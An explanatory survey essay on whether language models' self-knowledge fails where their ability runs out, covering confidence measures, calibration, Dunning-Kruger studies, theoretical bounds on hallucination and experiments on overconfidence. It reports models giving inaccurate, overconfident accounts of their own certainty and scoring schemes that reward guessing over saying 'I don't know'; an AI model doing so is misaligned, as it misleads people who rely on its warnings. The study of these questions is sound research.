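# Do language models stop knowing what they know at the limits of their ability?

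## What does it mean for a model to know what it knows, and how is that measured?

A large language model is a program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers train the model on a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, and then usually train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

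Language models write their mistakes in the same fluent prose as their correct answers, so a reader who cannot check an answer would like some warning when it may be wrong. The reader can ask the model how sure it is, allow it to decline, or tell it to review its work. All of these depend on self-knowledge, the model's ability to tell what it can and cannot answer or do. A model has self-knowledge to the extent that its signs of doubt coincide with its errors. This definition describes only performance and implies nothing about consciousness.

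A common worry is that models lose self-knowledge at the same point as ability, and so stop warning people when the warnings are needed. Testing this takes care because "knowing what it knows" refers to several abilities. A model's confidence may match its accuracy on average but fail to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model may also have a usable signal that it is likely to be wrong and still answer every question. Or it may decline questions sensibly but be poor at finding errors in its finished work. Confidence can also be measured from more than one source.

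### Reading a model's confidence

The most direct place is the token probabilities. The probability of a whole answer y to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1)

The product of token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers often take its T-th root, where T is the number of tokens, to compare answers of different lengths. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that sequence probability is the only confidence signal that exists by construction; researchers have to elicit or interpret all the others. But it applies to a specific wording, so a model may split its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" even when it is certain about the city.

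Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. It is easy to collect through any chat window and is the signal ordinary users see, but it depends heavily on how one asks. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to five small models in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass scored zero. Across questions, the numbers were barely correlated with the labels (a rank correlation of 0.13, where 1 is perfect) and not correlated with the passes (−0.07). Under the third format's scoring, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above two thirds, yet the models passed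 27% of the time after stating a confidence of 90 or more. At least in models of this size, the stated number is hard to interpret as a measure of some stable inner quantity.

A third approach is to ask the model the same question several times, perhaps ten, and compare the answers rather than use what the model writes about itself. If nine of the ten answers mean the same thing, output consistency is high. *Semantic entropy*, a common version of this measure, groups the answers by meaning and computes how spread out they are across the groups. Sampling ten answers takes ten times as much compute as sampling one, and the model can give the same wrong answer all ten times.

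The last signal lies inside the model. While it processes a question, a model represents the text as long lists of numbers, its internal activations. Researchers record these for questions where they know how the model did, and fit a small classifier, called a probe, to predict success:

P(correct) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers that the fitting procedure chooses, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A probe adds little computation to a single run, according to the survey of these signals in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026). But it needs access to the model's internals, which most commercial developers do not give.

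A probe may not measure only what a model knows. It may partly pick up which kinds of question the model tends to handle badly, which anyone could learn without looking inside the model. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree. For fact questions, a classifier that saw only the words of the question usually did as well as a probe on the early layers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of the visible answer could match or beat a probe.

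A model can estimate its chance of success before attempting a task (in-advance confidence) or judge whether its answer is right once it has one (after-the-fact confidence). People need in-advance confidence to decide whether to give the model a task, and after-the-fact confidence to decide whether to use the result. After-the-fact confidence can draw on more information, since working through a problem can expose a difficulty that the question alone did not show. Finding errors is harder than judging whether an answer is right, because the model must also locate what went wrong.

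### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which credits the measure to earlier work, sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

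ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N the total. Overconfidence is simpler: average confidence minus average accuracy over the whole set. The two can differ a good deal. A model with too much confidence on hard questions and too little on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect, can have an average overconfidence of zero and a large calibration error.

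The other property, discrimination, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its overall level. For many purposes it is the more important of the two. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

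Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers 90% confidence, and four of those are right. It gives the other five 60% confidence, and two of those are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 in the 90% bin and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in the 60% bin. Each bin holds half the answers, so the calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 0.15. Overconfidence is average confidence minus overall accuracy, 0.75 − 0.60, which is also 0.15.

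To compute the AUROC, we pair each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 17/24, or about 0.71.

A second model that gets the same six answers right but states 60% confidence every time has a calibration error of zero. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie, so its stated confidence does not distinguish its errors from its successes at all. The reverse can also happen. If the first model stated 99% and 95% instead of 90% and 60%, its calibration error would jump while its AUROC stayed the same.

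| Confidence given | Calibration error | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five, 60% on five | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| 99% on five, 95% on five | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.369 |

The last column shows the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. The score reflects both properties, and here the first model does slightly better than the perfectly calibrated one.

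Ghosh and colleagues compared confidence signals on 842 questions for which they had all of them. After rescaling, the models' stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.037, about half the 0.070 for agreement among samples. But it also had half the *resolution*, a measure of how far accuracy at each level of confidence departs from the overall average. The rescaled confidence was well calibrated because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy, much as a weather forecaster could be well calibrated by giving the yearly frequency of rain as the forecast every day.

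Plain agreement rates mislead in a similar way. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, separately, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's yes-or-no replies matched its performance 91% of the time, but it answered 93% of the questions correctly, so replying "yes" every time would have scored 93%. GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored lower than they would have by always replying "yes". Gemini 3 Flash had the highest agreement rate of the three, but on a measure that corrects for a general lean towards "yes", it was the worst at distinguishing questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

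These measures can be used to compare a model's confidence before and after it answers. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, averaged results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that on mathematics the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.61 before the attempt to 0.77 after it. On logic questions, these two models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better before the attempt. In five open models, Kale's probes beat stated confidence by 0.05 to 0.15 AUROC across the three subject areas.

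Abstention is declining to answer, or saying "I don't know". *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, also counts milder forms, such as an answer that the model partly withdraws. Abstention is a decision, so it depends on how bad an error would be as well as on self-knowledge. If the first model in the example declined whenever its confidence was below 90%, its error rate would fall from 40% to 20%, but it would lose two of its six right answers. The model that always states 60% can only answer every question or none, because its confidence is the same for all of them.

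A model that is poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones has to withhold many right answers to reduce its errors. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its errors down to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 and above. Published AUROCs on realistic factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

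### The 2022 starting point

Much of the current work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers tested models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Most of these models had been trained only to predict text. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size. But both accuracy and calibration dropped when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above".

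They then introduced two measures that later studies still use. One of them, P(True), measures the model's confidence after it has answered. The model writes an answer, then sees the question and that answer and has to choose "True" or "False"; P(True) is the probability it gives to "True". Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed around 50%. With a few examples, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, though less so for long answers such as code.

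P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's confidence, before answering a question, that it knows the answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an added output of the model to predict the share that would be right. This worked well on new trivia questions, with good calibration and an AUROC of 0.864. P(IK) also rose when the model was given useful information. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put a relevant encyclopedia article before the question.

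The weakness appeared on new kinds of task. After training on trivia alone, the AUROC of P(IK) was 0.687 for writing short Python functions, 0.624 for school mathematics problems and 0.606 for guessing the last word of a passage. Arithmetic was an exception, with excellent discrimination (0.928) but poor calibration. Predictions on unfamiliar tasks were mostly too low, and on the last-word task they were low even for passages that the model could complete. Adding that task to the training raised its AUROC to 0.853. The model had therefore failed to recognise an ability it had, which suggests that unfamiliarity and difficulty need separate treatment.

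Kadavath and colleagues also worried that P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for anyone. To check, they compared two models of equal size but different training data on the questions that only one of them got right. Each model's confidence was about 6 percentage points higher on the questions it got right than on those the other got right (for one model, 46% against 41%). P(IK) therefore partly reflects what the particular model knows, but the gap is small, and the general difficulty of the questions may account for much of the rest.

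It is not obvious how far these results apply to current systems. The study warned that further training for conversation would make models less well calibrated. It found this in its own models, although a single adjustment to their probabilities corrected most of the error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed developers' public reports on nine recent model families, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

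### Where a model's ability runs out

To ask whether self-knowledge fails at the limit of a model's ability, we need to define that limit. The most workable definition uses the model's success rate when it is asked the same question many times. The limit is the range of questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, between those it nearly always gets right and those it nearly always gets wrong.

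*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested 791,060 facts with eight attempts each. It labelled a fact "known" if at least 75% of the attempts were right, "weak" if at least 25% were, and "unknown" otherwise. The weak facts are at the limit, and they are the hardest to identify. When the researchers drew fresh attempts, 98.9% of the unknown labels stayed the same but only 59.6% of the weak ones did. This instability is expected with eight attempts, because if the true success rate is 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. A study with a single attempt per question cannot identify which questions are at the limit.

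Questions that people find hard can be easy for models, and vice versa, so human difficulty is an unreliable guide to where a model's limits lie. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) compared people and 18 models on questions meant to be easy for humans. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest categories for people and the hardest for models. Across 19 categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. The question writers were trying to make models fail, which probably exaggerates the reversal.

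On other tasks, models and people do tend to find the same questions hard. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used 160 puzzles about finding the best explanation, and found a correlation of 0.67 between the share of models and the share of people who got each one right. But greater ability does not seem to bring models closer to people's sense of difficulty. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models agreed more with one another about which exam questions were difficult, but that their shared view diverged from students' experience. A dataset's "hard" label is therefore a rough and sometimes wrong guide to the limit of any one model's ability.

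### Three versions of the claim

The strongest form of the claim is that self-knowledge collapses exactly at the limit of a model's ability. If so, discrimination would be good on questions the model usually gets right, then drop abruptly to near 0.5 on questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, while stated confidence stayed high and abstention did not rise. Discrimination might well recover on even harder questions, which a model could recognise as hopeless.

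A milder claim is that self-knowledge weakens gradually towards the limit. Discrimination would decline as the success rate falls, with no particular threshold, and confidence would also fall, but more slowly than accuracy. This version is much less alarming in practice, because someone who knows roughly how hard the work is could correct for the decline.

Self-knowledge may instead be unrelated to ability. Models with the same success rate would then differ widely in self-knowledge, depending on factors such as the kind of training, the wording of the request or the familiarity of the task. The last-word result of Kadavath and colleagues suggests this, though it comes from one task and one trained predictor.

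These are hard to tell apart because the AUROC itself changes with performance. Psychologists encountered this problem first. *How to measure metacognition* gives the extreme case of a person who guesses on every trial of a two-choice task. Their right answers are luck, so introspection can't distinguish them from the wrong ones. A milder version affects every in-advance estimate near the limit of a model's ability. If a model knows its exact success rate on each question in a large set, and those rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If the set includes only questions with rates between 25% and 75%, the same perfect self-knowledge gives 2/3, or 0.67. If every question has a rate of exactly 50%, it gives 0.5.

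We therefore can't treat a fall in AUROC near the limit as evidence of collapse until we compare it with the best possible score on those questions. Confidence given after answering isn't subject to this particular ceiling, because the model may be able to detect whether that specific answer is wrong.

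## Why might self-knowledge fail together with competence?

Four arguments suggest that a model's self-knowledge should run out where its ability does. The oldest comes from psychology and is about people.

### The skill of judging an answer

Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* that in many fields, producing a right answer takes the same skill as recognising one. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar writes faulty sentences and, for the same reason, can't see what is wrong with them. Kruger and Dunning called this combination a dual burden.

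"Unskilled and Unaware of It" (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) reports four studies in which Cornell University students took a test of humour, logic or grammar and then estimated how they compared with other students. On average, those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile (ahead of about 12% of the group) but placed themselves at the 62nd. On a logic test with 20 questions, they thought they had answered an average of 14.2 correctly, but had answered 9.6. Students in the top quarter tended to rank themselves too low.

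The last study also tested the explanation. After 140 students had attempted ten logic problems, half received a short lesson in solving such problems, and then all of them marked each of their own answers as right or wrong. The bottom quarter had solved an average of 0.3 problems. In that group, students who had the lesson marked 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, against 3.5 for those who didn't. The lesson also lowered their estimates of their own scores from 5.3 to 1.0, while the estimates of those who didn't have it rose slightly, from 5.8 to 6.3.

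But the main result, large overestimates at the bottom and smaller underestimates at the top, can arise even if everyone has the same insight into their own performance. Suppose that all students, good and bad, estimate their rank by one rule:

estimated percentile = 65 + 0.1 × (true percentile − 50)

A student at the 12th percentile then estimates 61, which is 49 points too high, and a student at the 88th estimates 69, which is 19 points too low. The factor of 0.1 is small because people's estimates follow their scores only weakly. The estimates cluster around a common value, so they are too high for the worst performers and too low for the best, an effect known as regression to the mean. The 65 reflects people's general belief that they are better than average, which makes the error larger at the bottom than at the top.

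Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, proposed this combination of regression and the better-than-average belief. In their replication, none of the explanatory variables they tested accounted for the pattern, and the difference between top and bottom scorers disappeared when they statistically removed either regression or the better-than-average belief. The original logic scores look much like what this combination would produce. The top quarter estimated that they had 14.0 right answers and the bottom quarter estimated 14.2, although the top quarter actually had 16.9.

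Kruger and Dunning anticipated part of this objection. They argued that regression alone would produce errors of similar size at both ends of the scale, and could not explain the effect of the lesson. People's belief that they are better than average can explain why the errors differ in size, but not why the lesson had an effect. The lesson shows that people mark their answers more accurately once they know how to solve the problems, but not that lack of skill is what usually makes people overestimate themselves.

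To separate the two explanations, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (*Skill and self-knowledge*, 2022) gave 151 students and graduates visual reasoning puzzles with two possible answers. They measured skill on 48 puzzles and used 90 others to measure self-estimates and confidence, so that a lucky score could not distort both measurements. The usual pattern of overestimation appeared. Weaker performers' confidence also separated their right answers from their wrong ones less well. But given how much information they had about the puzzles, as measured by their accuracy, their confidence judgements were no worse than anyone else's. They were also less confident than strong performers. The differences in self-knowledge did not cause the overestimation.

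Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, reached a conclusion closer to the original one. They repeated two of the original studies with about 4,000 people and found that the data were better fitted by a model in which low performers are worse at telling whether their answers are right. Both teams found this weakness in low performers, but they disagree about whether it causes the overestimation.

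This evidence gives a reason to expect a language model's discrimination to fall as its information runs out, but little reason to expect its confidence to rise. The regression argument also applies to language models. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that if confidence falls less than accuracy does as questions get harder, overconfidence has to grow.

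*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and found that they were most overconfident in languages where they did badly, such as COBOL and Prolog. But it ranked the languages by the same accuracy scores it subtracted from confidence to measure overconfidence, so regression to the mean could produce some of this pattern. Its correlation tables don't resolve this, because they use the gap between two measures of confidence instead of the gap between confidence and accuracy. The paper leaves open whether the effect is purely statistical.

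### Firm false beliefs

McIntosh and colleagues allowed for an exception. A person who consistently follows a wrong rule can give wrong answers with high confidence. That may well be what happened with the students who solved almost none of Kruger and Dunning's logic problems yet thought they had solved more than half.

Any system that checks its beliefs against its own memory faces the same difficulty. Suppose training has left a model with a false belief as strong as its true ones. If we ask it to check its answer, it draws on the same memory and returns the same answer with the same confidence.

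We can put this more exactly. Let s be everything inside the model that could affect its confidence at a given moment. The best confidence it can give is

P(correct | s)

which is the share of right answers among all the occasions when the model is in that state. If a true belief and a false one lead to the same s, they must get the same confidence. A model might hold many beliefs with equal firmness, of which 95% are true. It would then be right to state 95% for each of them, and it would be perfectly calibrated, but it could not pick out the false 5%.

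The problem is worse if the proportion of the model's firm beliefs that are true varies by subject. In a field full of popular misconceptions, perhaps only half of those beliefs are true. Unless the model can detect that it is in such a field, it will still state 95% confidence and be overconfident by 45 percentage points. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that large collections of training text contain many factual errors, which models can reproduce. A model may learn an error repeated on thousands of pages in much the same way as it learns a fact.

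This argument is sound for some errors but not for others. A model that half remembers a date may give a different one at each attempt, and its state then differs from its state when it knows the answer. By this argument, the danger also lies where misconceptions are common, which need not be where the model's ability is low. Experiments have to measure how many errors on unfamiliar questions are confident errors.

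### Why a calibrated model makes errors

Kalai and colleagues (three of the four are from OpenAI) also give a mathematical argument for why a model would state falsehoods even if its training text contained none. Their proof connects writing a valid statement to the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

A set of plausible statements consists of valid ones, V, and errors, E. The training text contains only statements from V. A base model, trained only to predict text, assigns each statement x a probability p̂(x). Its error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to E.

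Now construct a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are random errors. The model doesn't have to write anything. We count it as accepting a statement if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as rejecting it otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of items it misjudges (the subscript stands for "is it valid"), then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

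The factor of 2 shows up when the model accepts an error. That error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

When the model rejects valid statements, it has given each of them a low probability. These statements still have some total frequency in the training text, and a calibrated model must give all its low-probability statements a combined probability about equal to that frequency. The valid ones can receive at most |V|/|E| in total, so the rest of that probability must go to errors.

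The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in the training text. Training to predict text keeps δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down. The term |V|/|E| is also small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. If each person's birthday is a separate question, each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is about 0.5%.

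Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can do no better than chance at guessing it. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this will happen using a method from Alan Turing, in which the chance that the next item in a sample will be new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further statements would be about people whose birthday doesn't appear there at all.

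For N training examples, this leads to a second bound, which holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of examples whose fact appears only once, and |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to each question. If there are 100 million examples, sr is 20%, each question has 364 wrong dates and δ is zero, the model's error rate must be at least 18%.

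The proof applies even to a model that memorises every fact it saw once and errs only on people whose birthdays it never saw. The proof uses the facts seen once only to estimate how often those people come up.

The theorem allows for models that know what they don't know, and that memorising model is the best example. For a person absent from its training text, it answers "I don't know" as often as that text does, and otherwise picks one of the 365 dates with equal probability. Its token probabilities therefore show clearly which questions it can answer. It still makes errors because it imitates text in which people state birthdays, so it sometimes has to state one it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues add that a simple database could avoid all errors by replying "I don't know" to every question outside its contents. That database would have a large δ because it would imitate ordinary text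 poorly.

The inequality also runs in only one direction. A calibrated model that can't judge statements must make errors when it writes them, but a model that makes errors may still judge most statements well. Suppose a model puts half its probability on a single false sentence and spreads the rest over the true ones, giving each enough for the model to accept it. Then δ is zero and the model is wrong half the time, but it misjudges only one of the many possible errors on the test. The test uses random errors, whereas the errors a model makes are the ones it finds most likely, which are probably harder for it to recognise.

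The theorem also does not cover the widespread misconceptions of the previous argument, because it assumes that the training text contains no errors. *Innovation* (2026) makes the related point that in Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, from which this work grew, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce.

### The reward for guessing

Further training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers score models discourages this. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts, though the disagreement between its answers was a good sign that it didn't know.

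Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average than saying "I don't know" whenever the model has any chance of being right. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly and can only guess at the other 40. The first declines to answer those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets about 10 of them right and scores about 70, but also gives about 30 wrong answers. A developer who chooses the model with the higher score therefore gets the one that guesses. The scoring affects behaviour mainly on questions where the model has low confidence, since a confident model would answer under almost any scoring rule.

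The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right, p, is above the threshold, t. A threshold of 50% means losing one point for each error, 75% means losing three, and 90% means losing nine. At the 75% threshold, the model that declines still scores 60, while the model that guesses loses 90 points for its 30 errors and ends with −20.

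Stating the threshold lets the same model do well whether the penalty for errors is small or large. It also lets researchers test, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number, what Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration, which is whether the model's choices to answer or decline change correctly as the threshold changes.

The scoring argument is convincing about incentives, but it concerns abstention more than self-knowledge. A model could accurately estimate its chances of being right and still learn to answer every time. Training on such scores might also make those estimates less accurate. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less so afterwards. The chart suggests that training can harm calibration, but it doesn't show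 that right-or-wrong scoring was the cause.

### How ignorance and self-knowledge can coexist

Calibration doesn't require competence. A model that knows nothing about a set of four-option questions can choose at random, state 25% confidence each time, and be perfectly calibrated. In a more extreme example from Kalai and colleagues, a model that assigns the same probability to every possible string has a calibration error (δ) of zero without knowing anything about the language. Competence doesn't guarantee calibration either, since a model that is right 95% of the time could state 60% confidence every time.

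The ignorant model's AUROC on those questions is only 0.5, but it may be much higher on a set that also includes questions the model can answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a 25% chance of being right. If it states 100% confidence on the first half and 25% on the second, it is calibrated and its AUROC is 0.90. The AUROC is below 1 only because the model gives its lucky guesses the same confidence as its errors.

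To recognise the limits of its ability, a model has to notice which questions it can't answer, and that may not require knowing anything about the answers. Kruger and Dunning accepted this for people, most of whom easily recognise that they can't translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine. They suggested that people overestimate themselves only when they know enough to think they can produce a right answer.

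If the same holds for language models, their self-knowledge is most likely to fail on questions they know enough about to produce an answer but not enough to get it right. This would fit the strong version of the claim, in which discrimination collapses at the limit and recovers on hopeless questions. But recognising difficulty may not be enough to correct for it. Moore and Healy found that on difficult tasks people believe they are worse than others but still overestimate their own scores.

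The dual-burden argument also assumes that judging an answer is as hard as finding it. That is plausible for grammar, but many problems are easier to check than to solve. Finding the factors of a large number can be very difficult, while checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. A programmer can test code by running it, even if they couldn't have written it. Kruger and Dunning mention basketball coaches, who understand the game well but may be unable to play it at a high level.

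Models usually can't check recalled facts by calculation. If a model only vaguely remembers someone's birthday, a search might confirm the date, but no calculation will. Checking should therefore help more in mathematics and programming than in recall, provided that models can check reliably on problems they can barely solve.

Theory thus sets two firm limits on self-knowledge. A model can't tell its lucky guesses from its unlucky ones when it has no information about either, and it can't detect a false belief that is identical, from the inside, to its true ones. Neither limit means that self-knowledge must collapse suddenly where ability runs out. Whether it does depends on how many of the model's errors at that point are firm beliefs rather than guesses, and on how far its confidence falls as questions get harder, both of which only experiments can measure.

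## Does confidence fall as fast as accuracy when questions get harder?

When questions get harder, models state less confidence, but the drop is usually much smaller than the drop in accuracy. Michael and colleagues measured both over a wide range of difficulty, testing 11 models on six sets of questions, with their main analyses registered in advance. Five were reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers classed the other six, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3, as chat models. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

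That nine-point gap combines large errors in both directions. The table gives the average over the 11 models for each set.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions with four options | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension with four options | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
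| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles with five options | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| HaluEval | Judging an answer supplied by the researchers | 52% | 69% | +17 |

Weighting the six rows equally gives an average of 80% confidence and 73% accuracy, so the size of the overall gap depends on the mix of questions. For HaluEval, unlike the other sets, the researchers supplied the answers, about half of them false, and told the models to treat each as their own earlier answer. The 52% is therefore the share of supplied answers that were true and doesn't reflect how hard the questions were.

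The table broadly shows the hard-easy effect, but difficulty alone can't explain the models' confidence. They did better on the reading questions than on the trivia, yet were ten points less confident. The answer format may explain this. The models gave a single number for trivia but had to divide 100% among four options for the reading questions, which may have lowered their confidence in their top choice.

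The logic puzzles avoid this problem, because all the models answered the same 86 questions in the same format. Only the models that got most of them wrong were severely overconfident. Four models got 95% to 97% right, and their confidence was close to their accuracy, except for o3's, which was 15 points too low. The other seven got 29% to 45% right (guessing would give 20%) and were overconfident by 26 to 55 points. GPT-4o, for example, stated 86% confidence and was right 36% of the time.

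### Varying difficulty and nothing else

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses the person's age at death, then states how likely the guess is to be within a set margin (1, 5, 10 or 20 years) of the truth. One question is about an American man who has lived to at least 25, with a margin of five years.

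The true probability comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration, which list the chance qᵢ that a person of a given sex who reaches age i will die at that age. For a person who has reached age a, the chance that a guess g is right to within r years is

p = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, summed over ages i from g − r to g + r

where Sᵢ = (1 − q_a) × (1 − q_a+1) × … × (1 − qᵢ₋₁) is the chance of surviving from age a to age i. The best possible guess has the highest p, and that maximum measures how easy the question is. It averaged 56.8% over the whole set. Ten of the 11 models averaged between 53.0% and 54.5%, so they were guessing almost as well as anyone could. What separated them was their confidence.

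With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence moved in the right direction, but not far enough. The slope of a straight line through the two points is

(80.5 − 34.2) / (92.0 − 9.6) = 46.3 / 82.4 ≈ 0.56

so confidence fell by about 5.6 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy. In percentage points, the line is

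confidence ≈ 28.8 + 0.562 × accuracy

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the overconfidence:

overconfidence ≈ 28.8 − 0.438 × accuracy

The gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy is zero when accuracy is about 66%. At 90% accuracy, the model is underconfident by about 11 points. At 50% it is overconfident by 7 points, and at 10% by 24. The same linear relationship between confidence and accuracy produces all of these errors. Any line with a slope below 1 that crosses the line of perfect calibration gives overconfidence below the crossing point and underconfidence above it. A researcher who tested only very hard questions would find gross overconfidence and might conclude that self-knowledge had collapsed there, even though confidence was falling more slowly than accuracy by the same ratio at every level of difficulty.

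Under such a rule, confidence also still rises with the chance of being right, so discrimination, as measured by AUROC, is the same as it would be with perfect calibration. Someone who knew the line could correct for it by reading a stated 50% as 38%. But these averages give only two points, which always lie on a straight line, so they can't show that the relation is straight in between. They also hide large differences between the models.

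### Reasoning models and chat models

The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Michael and colleagues also calculated a hard-easy coefficient for each model, which is how many points of overconfidence the model gains for each point of added difficulty. A coefficient of 0 means that confidence falls by a point for each point of added difficulty, and 1 means that it doesn't change. The average was 0.168 for reasoning models and 0.732 for chat models. Since nearly all the models guessed close to the optimum, a 10-point fall in accuracy corresponded to a fall in confidence of roughly 8 points for reasoning models and less than 3 for chat models.

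Claude Haiku 3 had a coefficient of 0.996. Its stated confidence averaged about 80% and barely changed whether the margin was one year or 20. At the other extreme, DeepSeek-R1 had a coefficient of 0.053. The two groups were not cleanly separate, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study classed as a chat model, had a coefficient of 0.192. It was the only chat model to solve nearly all the logic puzzles. Excluding it would raise the chat average to 0.84.

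Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from having memorized life tables, which are public and can be used to calculate the probabilities. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the models' written reasoning for signs of this. It rated the evidence as strong in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two models with the lowest coefficients, and in half of o3's. It found no strong evidence in any response from GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 3.

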